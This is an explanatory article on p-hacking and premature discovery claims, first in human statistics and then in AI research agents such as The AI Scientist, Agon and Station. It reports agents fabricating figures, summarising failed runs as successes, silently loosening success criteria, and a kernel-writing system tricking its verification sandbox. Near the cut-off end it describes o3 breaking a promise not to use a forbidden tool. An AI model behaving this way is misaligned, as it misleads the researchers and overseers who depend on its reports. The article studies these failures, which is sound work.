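# P-hacking and premature discovery claims by AI research agents

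## How noise becomes a finding, and what an AI scientist system does

P-hacking is the practice of trying several analyses, or several runs of an experiment, and reporting the favourable ones as if they were the only ones. Statisticians and psychologists first described it in human researchers, but it is now also a concern with AI research agents, which are language models with tools that carry out research steps such as coding, running experiments, analysing data and writing up. An AI scientist system is a pipeline of one or more such agents that goes from an idea to a finished paper with little or no human help. These systems sometimes make premature discovery claims, announcing a result before running the checks that could show it to be noise or a bug. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame training that rewards positive results, others blame the habit of keeping the best of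 many runs, and others see a temporary weakness in tools that could eventually be more rigorous than people.

### How chance produces a result

Suppose a researcher gives one group of patients a drug that does nothing and another group a sugar pill. The two groups will still differ a little, because patients differ. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. *A bad definition of statistical significance* (Gelman, 2015) explains that, by convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the drug has a 97% chance of working. The American Statistical Association's *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) warns that the p-value describes the data in relation to a hypothesis, and is not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

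A false positive is a reported effect that does not exist. When there is no effect, a single test at the 0.05 threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time and comes out non-significant the other 95%. Now let the researcher run k independent tests, all of effects that do not exist. The chance that every one of them comes out non-significant is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one false positive is the remainder:

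1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

This is 5% for k = 1, about 23% for k = 5, and about 64% for k = 20. Fourteen tests are enough to make a false positive more likely than not.

The problem with running twenty tests comes from reporting only the significant one. Readers then see a p-value below 0.05 and have no reason to doubt it. If they knew about all twenty, they could see that one significant result is what chance alone would produce on average. Wasserstein and Lazar therefore judge that selective reporting leaves p-values "essentially uninterpretable", and they advise researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every analysis they ran.

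In practice the tests are usually variants of one analysis, each easy to defend, rather than twenty separate experiments. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how this affects the false-positive rate. They simulated experiments with 20 observations per group, drawing every observation from the same distribution so that no effect existed. For each set of liberties a researcher might take, they generated 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one of the resulting analyses reached p < 0.05.

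| Liberty | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| A. Two outcome measures: test either one, or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Test at 20 observations per group; if not significant, add 10 and test again | 7.7% |
| C. Adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or not at all | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions; compare any two, or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
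| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| A, B, C and D | 60.7% |

Each liberty alone roughly doubles the nominal 5% false-positive rate, but all four together raise it to 61% because the options multiply. Three outcome tests, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender and four ways of comparing conditions allow up to 72 analyses of a single dataset. If those 72 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be more than 97%. The actual rate is lower because the tests reuse the same observations, so their results overlap heavily. The first row shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Three independent tests would give a rate of 14%, but the two outcome measures correlate at 0.5 and the rate is 9.5%. With a stricter threshold of p < 0.01, all four liberties together still gave a rate of 21.5%.

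Liberty B is a mild case of optional stopping, which means checking the results as data come in and stopping once they are significant. In a more extreme version, the simulated researcher started with 10 observations per group, tested again after each additional observation per group, and stopped at significance or at 50 observations per group. The false-positive rate was 22%.

Simmons and colleagues also produced a false finding with real participants. In their first write-up, 20 students heard either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). A song cannot change a birth date, so the finding is certainly false, although every number in the write-up was true. In fact, the study had 34 students, a third song and a long list of questions about matters such as political orientation and Canadian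 quarterbacks. The experimenters checked for significance after about every ten participants. They also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33. Simmons and colleagues do not think that researchers who work this way are usually dishonest. They attribute the practice to real ambiguity about the right analysis, combined with the wish for a significant result.

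### One analysis can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one test can still get a misleading p-value if they choose the test after looking at the data. This researcher has not searched through many p-values, but with different data they would have chosen a different, equally sensible test. The p-value is calculated as if they had fixed the test before seeing the data.

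Gelman and Loken give the example of a study of whether Democrats do better on a maths problem about health care and Republicans on one about the military. The pattern might appear only among men, which fits the theory if men are more ideological, or only among women, which fits if women are more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide what to do with independents and which points on a seven-point scale count as Democrat. One hypothesis therefore corresponds to many possible tests, and the data influence which one the researcher runs. These many defensible choices, called forking paths, let the data shape the result even when the researcher runs only one analysis. Making a single comparison therefore doesn't rule out the problem, although Gelman (2018) recounts in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* that researchers usually offer this, sincerely, as proof that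 they have not p-hacked. Gelman and Loken acknowledge that forking paths do little harm where effects and samples are large and measurement is precise.

Researchers can also change the hypothesis to fit the data. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, coined the term HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) for presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as if it had come first. *The Costs of HARKing* likens this to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn wall and then paints targets around the bullet holes. Forming a new hypothesis from surprising data is ordinary science, but it is wrong to hide that the data came first, because the data that suggested a hypothesis cannot also be an independent test of it.

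In a preregistration, researchers file a dated public record of their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the data. The plan may include a decision rule, a statement of which results will count as support for the hypothesis.

### The machine-learning version

Many machine-learning papers contain no p-values. They typically claim that a new method scores higher than an old one on some benchmark, and researchers guard against chance results by dividing the data into three sets. They fit the model to the training set and use the validation set to choose between versions of it, such as versions with different learning rates (how far the model adjusts at each step). They keep back the test set to measure the finished method once.

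The word "once" matters because a test score depends partly on ability and partly on luck. The luck comes from which examples ended up in the test set and from the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. The seed determines things such as the network's initial state and the order in which it meets the training examples, so the same code gives different scores with different seeds. If a researcher measures twenty versions on the test set and keeps the highest score, the selection favors versions that got lucky, and the winning score tends to overstate that version's ability. The researcher has then used the test set as validation data and has no unused data left to reveal the error. This is called post-hoc selection, which means choosing what to report after seeing how each candidate scored on the data used for the final evaluation.

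Test scores can also be misleadingly high when no one has selected among results. If some test examples also appear in the training data, a model can answer them from memory.

The older forms of p-hacking all have counterparts in machine learning experiments. Trying more random seeds resembles running more tests, and training until the model's curve happens to cross the competing method's is optional stopping. Changing the dataset or the metric after a disappointing run is a forking path.

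### From idea to paper

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university collaborators, shows where such choices arise in automated research. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented a first version of the system, which extends a code template written by people and produces a paper for about $15. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the template and let the system search through many experiments. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, described the system both with and without the template. The later version uses models from 2024 and 2025, but the sequence of steps does not depend on them.

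The system begins by prompting a language model for research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan of experiments. It searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work. No experiment has run yet, so a hypothesis written at this stage is a real prediction. However, the 2024 design can give the model the review scores of earlier finished papers, so past success can influence which ideas it proposes next. In their own experiments, Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for those scores.

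In the template version, the agent runs one experiment, writes notes on it, and uses the results to plan the next, up to five times. This process is a forking path by design, but competent people also work this way, and the developers were impressed that the system revised its network in response to weak early results. Such revision does no statistical harm if the final measurement uses data that played no part in it.

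The template-free version replaces this single line of experiments with a tree. Each node is one experiment, with its plan, code, metrics and plots. The system marks a node as buggy, and may try to repair it, if the code crashes or if a vision-language model, which can read images, finds the plots unclear or misleading. The outcome of a run therefore affects how much scrutiny it gets. When a mistake lets the code run and leaves the plots looking tidy, a language model's comments on the code are the main remaining check.

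Most of the selection happens during the tree search, which has four stages: building a working prototype, tuning settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations (experiments that remove one component to see whether it mattered). Within each stage, a language model selects which working nodes to develop further, based on performance metrics, how training progressed, and the quality of the plots. At the end of the stage, it selects the best node as the starting point for the next. Yamada and colleagues list limits of 21, 12, 12 and 12 nodes for the four stages, so a single paper can result from more than fifty experiments.

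Two features of the design reduce false positives. The main experiments and the ablations stop when a preset computing budget runs out, which prevents optional stopping, where the results determine when a stage ends. The system also repeats each chosen experiment with new seeds and reports the mean and the spread, which should expose a result that depended on a lucky seed. Repetition does less to expose luck in the data, since the new runs normally use the same examples. It also does not guarantee a clean test set. The system is instructed to use public datasets with ready-made training, validation and test portions where it can, but the agent writes the code that loads the data and computes the metrics, so keeping the portions separate depends on that code being correct. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code for one of the system's papers, they found that roughly 57% of the test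 set overlapped with the training set.

The write-up comes after all the results are in, so HARKing and selective reporting can easily enter there. The writing model receives the original idea and summaries of the experiments, with an instruction to represent the results accurately. It also selects which figures to feature, move to an appendix or drop. For the paper with the overlapping data, the original idea called for two established benchmarks, plus machine translation and another real-world task, but the finished paper reported only on synthetic arithmetic expressions. It kept the original hypothesis, that a penalty during training would help networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the penalty had not helped. In one paper, the 2024 version of the system included the results of every experiment it had run, but described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3%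 improvement on a measure where lower is better.

An automated reviewer then grades the paper. A language model writes five reviews under the guidelines of a major conference, and another call to the model, in the role of a senior editor, merges them into a decision. The reviewer receives the PDF of the manuscript but not the trace log, which is the full record of what the agent did, including discarded runs. It therefore has no independent way to count the attempts behind a result. The scores also allow further selection, because anyone who generates many papers can keep those that score best.

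People made the final selection. For a test at a 2025 machine-learning workshop devoted to negative results, the system produced about forty ideas, and Yamada and colleagues chose three. They ran the whole pipeline several times on each idea with different seeds, then submitted the best manuscript for each, judging by coherence and scientific quality. Lu and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, give the criteria as fit with the workshop's topic, correct code and correct formatting. Effect size was not among the stated criteria, although the people choosing could see the finished results. One of the three papers, on arithmetic expressions, scored 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. They say they wanted to learn whether the system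 could produce at least one paper that passes peer review, not how often it does so.

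## What research agents have been seen to do

Mistakes like those in the AI Scientist's papers also appear in other systems. Most of the evidence comes from developers describing their own agents, so it is more reliable about which errors occur than about how often.

### Good news from bad results

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, published in October 2025, gave an early list of these behaviors. The company, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, had spent several months letting agents run experiments. The agents could do useful work. One, given a model trained on DNA and an open-ended request to find something interesting inside it, rediscovered a signal that human researchers had reported in the paper introducing the model. But Goodfire also found its agents "biased toward optimism". A programming agent can keep fixing its code until it passes a set of tests, but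 a research agent has no such test for whether an experiment is finished or its result is correct. It has to judge for itself, and Goodfire's agents tended to judge generously.

Some research agents cut corners, which Goodfire calls shortcutting. An agent that cannot get past a bug may generate synthetic data so that it can still deliver a final result. In one case, an agent could not download the dataset it needed, so it drew a figure without any measurements, showing the trend "that we'd expect to see for this task".

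Goodfire uses "p-hacking" more loosely than statisticians do, for any misleadingly positive account of a negative result. In one of its examples, which fits the usual meaning, an agent tries 100 inputs, gets a positive result on one, and emphasises that one in the write-up. In the other, an agent described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the method flags) into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means little until it is compared with chance, and the chance score depends on how common positive cases are. If half of all cases are positive, tossing a coin scores about 0.5, and flagging every case scores 0.67. If 1% are positive, flagging every case scores about 0.02, so 0.5 is respectable.

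The last behaviour on Goodfire's list is "eureka"-ing, or mistaking a bug for a breakthrough. An agent makes an error, gets 100% accuracy as a result and accepts it at face value. An experienced researcher would probably first suspect that the correct answers had leaked into the model's input. Goodfire gives no counts for any of these behaviours and expects many of them to disappear as models improve.

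### How a failed run becomes a reported success

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a system of six agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that generated ideas, formed hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the output, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. Of the four ideas that reached the experimental stage, three failed and one became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

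| Idea | What happened | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game-playing agents that cooperate with unfamiliar partners | The code was a simplified skeleton, and the coding agent kept returning to an unmaintained library | Failed during execution |
| Planning by tree search in an unpredictable environment | Training was too slow, so the coding agent dropped the tree search; the test was so easy that both methods scored almost perfectly | Failed at evaluation |
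| Training a model of the environment on what a vision-language model perceives, instead of on pixels | The code supplied zeros in place of real rewards, and the baseline scored 95% below established benchmarks | Failed at evaluation |
| Detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) from inconsistent answers | The method did not work, and the system turned to explaining why | Accepted paper |

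Trehan and Chopra found that their models "consistently reported success despite clear failures", and they traced this to the files that the evaluating agent read. Each experiment produced raw logs of errors, individual outputs and scores, which the coding agent summarised in a report file. These summaries tended to keep the encouraging headline figures and omit the signs of failure. The evaluating agent read the report instead of the logs, and once it approved the result, the agents that outlined and wrote the paper relied on that approval. An error that was obvious in the logs could therefore reach the manuscript without any agent explicitly denying it. At the writing stage, Claude Code also called the work "the first ever paper" in its area or claimed "seminal contributions", whatever the results were.

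The evaluating agent caught some problems and missed others. In the project with the missing rewards, it rated the fidelity of the implementation "Low" and concluded that the broken set-up had hidden any signal. In the tree-search project, it noticed that the method no longer matched its name. In the project that led to the accepted paper, it did not flag degenerate outputs or statistically insignificant results until a person stepped in. The first draft of that paper stressed the positive aspects and played down the limitations. People and Claude Code edited the draft in two rounds, the second to tone down the claims.

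That paper also shows an agent changing its hypothesis after a result. The original hypothesis was that jailbreak prompts would make a model's answers vary more, which could be used to detect the attack. When this failed, the revision agent replaced it with hypotheses about the failure. One of these, that the method would do worse than simple alternatives on the same benchmark, largely restated what the first experiment had suggested. Another predicted that the method would also fail on a second benchmark, which is closer to an independent test. The abstract gives the original hypothesis and reports that the method missed 85–98% of attacks, so the paper avoids the concealment that makes HARKing misleading.

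The case study covers only four ideas from three areas of machine learning, so it cannot show how common these failures are. Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that they identified the failures by qualitative observation rather than systematic measurement, and that they cannot tell which design changes separated the one successful attempt from the three unsuccessful ones. They suspect that the cause is training models to be agreeable, but the case study does not test this. They also cite Bubeck and colleagues, who independently observed the same habit in 2025 experiments with GPT-5, in which models would "confidently declare victory when numerical signals are still obviously noise".

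*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that had run thousands of experimental cycles in more than ten fields by June 2026. A "scientist" agent plans and interprets the experiments, a "coder" runs them and an "auditor" checks the work. In a robotics project, the training loss fell from 0.37 to 0.09 and the system reported that the robot was learning, but the robot's success rate at the task was zero throughout.

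Both numbers can be correct. When a robot learns by imitation, the loss measures how closely its individual movements match recorded demonstrations. Success requires a long chain of movements to work, and one small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covers. A falling loss is therefore a reason to check the success rate, but the system treated it as a substitute. Sun and colleagues blame an agent that accepted "a progress-shaped summary" without returning to the raw logs. Trehan and Chopra found something similar. The system also treated a smoke test, a quick five-episode trial meant to show that the code runs, as a finished result. Five episodes are weak evidence, because a robot that succeeds 60% of the time will complete five in a row about 8% of the time.

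An appendix that Agon wrote gives the same two loss figures but presents them as a clean negative result and openly states the zero success rate. Either Agon corrected its reading at some point, or its later account makes its work look better than it was. The misreading may therefore have been temporary and not the project's final conclusion.

Sun and colleagues also mention a paper drafted around invalid metrics files, and Agon's appendix gives the details. The auditor had checked that the right folders existed and held the right number of files, but had not opened the files. More than thirty contained placeholders instead of results. The system then drafted a manuscript about results that did not exist.

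### Explaining failure away, and giving up too soon

Agents can also accept a bad result too readily. One of Agon's projects used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible moves and concentrates on those that bring high rewards. A bug had inverted the reward, so the search pursued the worst available option at every step. The agent blamed the poor performance on the rule that balances exploring new moves against repeating good ones. Its explanation sounded competent, but it had not looked at the reward values. Sun and colleagues see this error and overexcitement as the same failure to weigh evidence, in which the system explains away strong evidence that something is broken and accepts weak evidence that something works.

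The system could also redefine success. In one case the success rate jumped from zero to 100% because the system had silently weakened the criterion, and in another it loosened the criterion to allow a tracking error of five metres. Sun and colleagues cite a count from another source, the benchmark DeployBench, where the agent stopped of its own accord after checking a weaker target than the task required in 97 of 154 failures.

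At other times Agon dropped an idea as soon as the first experiment came back negative. That is usually a mistake, because first experiments often fail through a bug in the code. Even when the code is correct, a single negative run is weak evidence against a method, since the settings may be poor or the sample too small to reveal a real effect. Giving up at this point can produce a false negative, which is harder to discover than a false positive because nobody publishes the abandoned idea or tries to replicate it.

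Du and Chung (2026) designed Station, the system described in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, partly with this problem in mind. Six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. Every 50 rounds, each agent has to review its own conduct, and one review prompt asks whether it has over-interpreted its results, "for example by claiming that an entire method class is ineffective" after one specific run. The prompt is evidence that the developers considered this error worth guarding against, but it doesn't show how often agents make it. Another prompt lists hopping between directions as a common failure of agents, along with the opposite failure of working endlessly on a futile approach.

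Du and Chung also measured persistence. Besides the self-reviews, Station has a supervising agent that holds the others to a chosen direction for at least 60 rounds. On a task where the agents had to rediscover the findings of an existing paper, the full system recovered 75.8% of them. Without the supervisor and the reviews, it recovered 57.9%, and the average project lasted 55.5 rounds instead of 67.0. The difference in project length is expected, since the supervisor refuses nearly every request to switch. The drop in findings is more informative, and it was largest for those that required an agent to build on its earlier results. However, each version was run only three times, and both mechanisms were removed together, so it is unclear which one mattered.

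Station also produced a finding that later work overturned. The agents were studying subliminal learning, in which one language model passes on a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another model that trains on its apparently unrelated output, such as strings of digits. They used a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and a setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. They reported that the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks and failed to transfer at high ones. According to Du and Chung, a follow-up by another researcher showed that this pattern disappears if one tunes the learning rate separately for each rank and uses enough training data. The high-rank runs had failed because of how the agents trained them, but the agents attributed the failure to the rank itself. Human researchers working at the same time had published the same pattern,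 so this mistake is not unique to agents.

### Claims that reached the public

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim of kernels 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Sakana AI reported speed-ups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another, but a median of 1.34 times across all 250 tasks.

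Outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce the claimed gains, and Import AI reported that one Twitter user had found kernels that cheated the evaluation. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's subsequent correction, which conceded that a system of this kind can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The evaluation code was supposed to check that each kernel computed the right answer before timing it, but the system had found a memory exploit that let kernels skip this check in a number of cases. Those kernels could then record fast times without computing the right answer.

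Researchers at the company later measured the effect of such loopholes. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a reworked system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for this work. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 once they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. In some flawed tasks, the correct output barely changes from one input to another, so a kernel can pass without doing the full computation. Some of these kernels appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. In an ordinary average over 200 tasks, a single false speed-up of 100 times adds about 0.5 to the result, so a handful of them can account for most of an apparent gain. Lange and colleagues also built a stricter benchmark with varied inputs, on which their best kernels for individual operations were up to 2.5 times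 faster than PyTorch's. These figures come from a different system, so they are not a recalculation of the February claims.

When Edison Scientific launched its AI scientist system, Kosmos, in November 2025, it disclosed a different weakness, that the system often "chases statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings" (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025, *Kosmos*). The user supplies a dataset and a broad objective, and the system repeatedly analyzes data, searches the literature and generates hypotheses before writing a report (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). According to the launch announcement, a typical run involves 1,500 papers and 42,000 lines of analysis code.

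A true finding can still be irrelevant. In a dataset of 40,000 people, a correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant at the 0.05 level but explains only one ten-thousandth of the variation. The effect may well be real, in which case more data will not make it go away. Rodriques and Hinks separately report that longer runs are more likely to pursue spurious correlations. These are false positives, and each extra test makes them more likely.

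Rodriques and Hinks report that 79.4% of Kosmos's conclusions are accurate, so about one in five is wrong. If errors were independent, a report with ten conclusions would contain at least one error about 90% of the time. Rodriques and Hinks also say they often run Kosmos several times on the same objective to sample different lines of inquiry, which is a sensible way to explore as long as users disclose the number of runs.

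### Fabrication, selection, misreading and wording

These cases involve four faults that discussions of AI research often conflate. Each is a different problem with the paper, so a checker would need to see different things to identify each one.

| Fault | What is wrong | Example | What would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | No experiment produced the data | A figure drawn from the expected trend | Tracing each number back to a run |
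| Selective reporting | The results are real, but the unfavourable ones are missing | One positive input out of 100 | The full trace log |
| Misreading noise | The results are real, but chance or a bug could explain them | A five-episode trial treated as a finished result | Repeating the experiment and testing the code |
| Inflated wording | The description goes beyond the results | "Seminal contributions" | Comparing the text with its own numbers |

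Only selective reporting is p-hacking in the strict sense. Goodfire also uses the term for inflated wording, which is a lesser problem because a careful reader can correct for it using the paper alone. Fabrication is the most serious problem, and it may be common in some settings. Sun and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks, where a coding agent reported fabricated or synthesised results in 8 of the 10 tasks that tested experimentation. Synthetic data is not always fabrication, since a placeholder figure is invented evidence only if the agent doesn't label it as a placeholder.

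The AI CUDA Engineer is a case of misreading, though it is easy to mistake for fabrication. Its kernels did run as fast as reported, but they had evaded a check, and the people who announced the results mistook a bug in the measurement for a discovery. Agon's weakened success criterion belongs with selective reporting, even though the system may have run only one experiment. It had obtained a success rate of zero under the original criterion, and a reader who learns only of the 100% can't know that.

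## The case that training teaches models to report good news

Most recorded errors by research agents make results look better than they are. Carelessness alone would produce errors in both directions, so one possible explanation is that the models learned this bias in training. Proponents of this view attribute it to different parts of training, each of which would leave different evidence.

### Rewarding the agreeable answer

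Trehan and Chopra think their agents' overexcitement probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training "where models are rewarded for being agreeable and helpful to humans". They say this inclines models towards optimistic readings even when the evidence points the other way.

In this stage, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process can reward false reports even if nobody involved wants them, because a rater comparing two summaries of an experiment usually can't rerun it and may simply prefer the one in which the experiment worked.

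Even a slight preference can become a strong habit. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a cheerful or a frank report of a failed experiment, and raters choose the cheerful one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard method, the algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original model. If the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, the odds of a cheerful report at the end of training are

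1.5^(1/β) to 1

With β = 1, the model writes the cheerful report 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference. With β = 0.1, it writes the cheerful report over the frank one by about 58 to 1. Real training stops short of this optimum, and raters care about many other qualities, so the example shows how amplification works but can't be used to estimate its size.

The physicist Brian Spears saw this kind of behaviour when he used GPT-5 to simulate burning fusion fuel. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the collection by Bubeck and colleagues that Trehan and Chopra cite, he writes that the model presented null, noisy or invalid results as triumphs. He blames its "eagerness to please", and says that it silently replaced detailed calculations with approximations "with trends it knows I want". The match with what he wanted is the most important detail, because ordinary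 incompetence would not produce it, but it is still one user's impression. Spears also found that GPT-5 was very good at fixing such errors once he pointed them out, so it didn't lack the skill to do better.

Agents usually work in loops, revising an output several times, and each round is another opportunity for sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what it expects the user to want. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested a simplified version of such a loop. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated, was truthful. When a follow-up only asked the model if it was sure and told it to reconsider, 4–11% of the verdicts changed. When the follow-up contradicted the model, whichever answer it had given, between 15.5% and 34% changed. On average, contradiction changed 19.4% of all verdicts from right to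 wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. Because about 60% of the initial answers were correct, random reversals would also have turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, but the imbalance would have been smaller.

Jittham thinks approval training fits these results, because a person who asks for reconsideration has usually seen a mistake. However, the study's numbers are inconsistent, since those two reversal rates imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points but it reports a fall of 6.3. The study is therefore better evidence that models give way than of how much they do. It also used older models and scripted follow-ups instead of a working agent. Accuracy also fell by about 3.5 points when the models listed reasons for and against their answer without anyone disagreeing, so sycophancy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

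Deference doesn't always favour good news. An agent that defers to a sceptical reviewer would abandon true findings. Training for approval pushes a model towards reporting success only if the person or agent it is responding to seems to hope for success.

### No test that a null result can pass

Goodfire distinguishes developer agents, which build or repair software, from experimenter agents, which try to find something out. An experimenter agent has no equivalent of a software test, so it has to judge when to accept a null result instead of trying more strategies, and how suspicious to be of a result that looks too good. Human researchers learn this from experience and write little of it down. Goodfire adds that models have far more public code and bug reports to learn from than records of well-run experiments, and that the benchmarks AI developers compete on mostly measure software tasks.

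Goodfire's argument can be taken further. When developers train a model on coding tasks, a program runs the tests and rewards the model if they pass. These tasks normally have a solution, so a report that the approach does not work gets no reward. In research, that report is often the right answer. A model that carried over the habit of working until it passes would keep trying until something appeared to work, even if only by chance, and then stop.

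The mathematician Timothy Gowers's experience, also described in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, fits this argument better than it fits simple agreeableness. GPT-5 solved well-defined subproblems for him in seconds, and GPT-5 Pro explained why some of his more precise ideas could not work. When he asked open-ended questions or offered sketchy ideas, the models told him the ideas worked and supplied details that turned out to be wrong when checked. A model that had only learned to agree would have endorsed the precise ideas too.

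A larger trial supports the same conclusion. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each, and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, declared the hypotheses false, and presented these negative results as substantive findings, although the tests were too weak to support them.

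This is a failure to judge when a question is settled, not a bias towards good news. Both runs ended with more than half of the usage budget unspent, so the agents could have kept looking for a positive result. A repeat of one project with a different model and software reproduced nearly all the failures. Two projects are too few to show what agents usually do, but they count against the idea that training has given models a general tendency to report success.

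### A literature with the failures left out

Models also learn from published papers, and researchers publish their successes more readily than their failures. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that AI scientist systems could turn this publication bias "from a slow epistemic tax into a fast systems failure". The paper defines a null result gap, Δ, for the hypotheses in a field's published literature:

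Δ = (share presented as successful) − (share that are true or replicate)

For psychology, Chauhan assumes that the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful. A project that repeated 100 psychology studies replicated about 36% of them, which gives a gap of 0.56. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. All three fields have unusually well-documented replication problems.

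An AI scientist system could then widen the gap at each step. A search for a hypothesis tends to return papers that support it, a language model turns mixed evidence into a tidy story, and an automated reviewer favours confident, novel claims. Chauhan assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is about 2.18. The multipliers are assumptions informed by related research, not measurements of any system. Chauhan's model also requires each one to be at least 1, so it cannot represent a pipeline that corrects the bias it inherited. Chauhan calls the result an index rather than a literal enlargement of the gap, because the result for psychology is 1.22 and a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1.

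The paper describes four ways in which the bias could do harm:

| Failure mode | What happens | Evidence Chauhan offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident rediscovery | A system proposes an idea that later studies have already refuted | A constructed example about ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use, which a large replication did not support |
| Ghost evidence accumulation | Several systems rely on the same biased papers and cite one another, so a shared error looks like agreement | Invented citations in accepted conference papers |
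| Replication laundering | One system cites another's claim, which later reappears as a confirmation | No direct evidence |
| Confidence miscalibration | A system is highly confident in claims that nobody has replicated | A ChatGPT model wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers without mentioning the problems |

Replication laundering is the failure most relevant to premature discovery claims. Suppose one system publishes a lucky result as a discovery, and a second system cites it in support of a similar claim. When the first system searches the literature again, it finds two papers supporting its idea, although nobody has repeated the experiment. Tracing the citations would expose the loop, but a system that only counts supporting papers would miss it. Chauhan acknowledges that the case for this failure is structural. The evidence for ghost evidence is also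 a poor match, because it concerns invented citations to papers that do not exist, while ghost evidence consists of real papers that share a mistake.

Mathematics has a related gap in its records. GPT-5 helped Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke solve a problem posed by Paul Erdős. They then wrote in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that models were poor at perceiving the "negative space" of mathematics. The models suggested plausible strategies but overlooked obvious examples that blocked them, and were too confident in existing methods. Sawhney and Sellke were not surprised, because mathematicians "don't systematically record" why a problem is out of reach or why the more obvious strategy fails. Trehan and Chopra extend the point to research in general. A paper's reference list, for instance, shows which sources its authors used but not which they learned to ignore.

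*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate the effect of the literature from that of approval training. The researchers gave 26 models puzzles from recent preprints and asked them for hypotheses. In only 0.8% of papers had the human authors proposed that there was no effect, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed such a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

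Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias and sycophancy as possible causes. They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. If the further training suppressed null hypotheses, base models should propose more of them, but they did not do so consistently. This favours publication bias as an explanation for which hypotheses models propose, though not necessarily for how they report results.

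### Learning to please the grader

Some reinforcement learning uses an automated grader, a program or model that scores each output, instead of human raters. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues the grader's approval looks the same as one that does what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

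They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents such as news articles and memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that required a forbidden editing tool, after promising a supervisor not to use it. The experimenters repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in one reinforcement-learning run:

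| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
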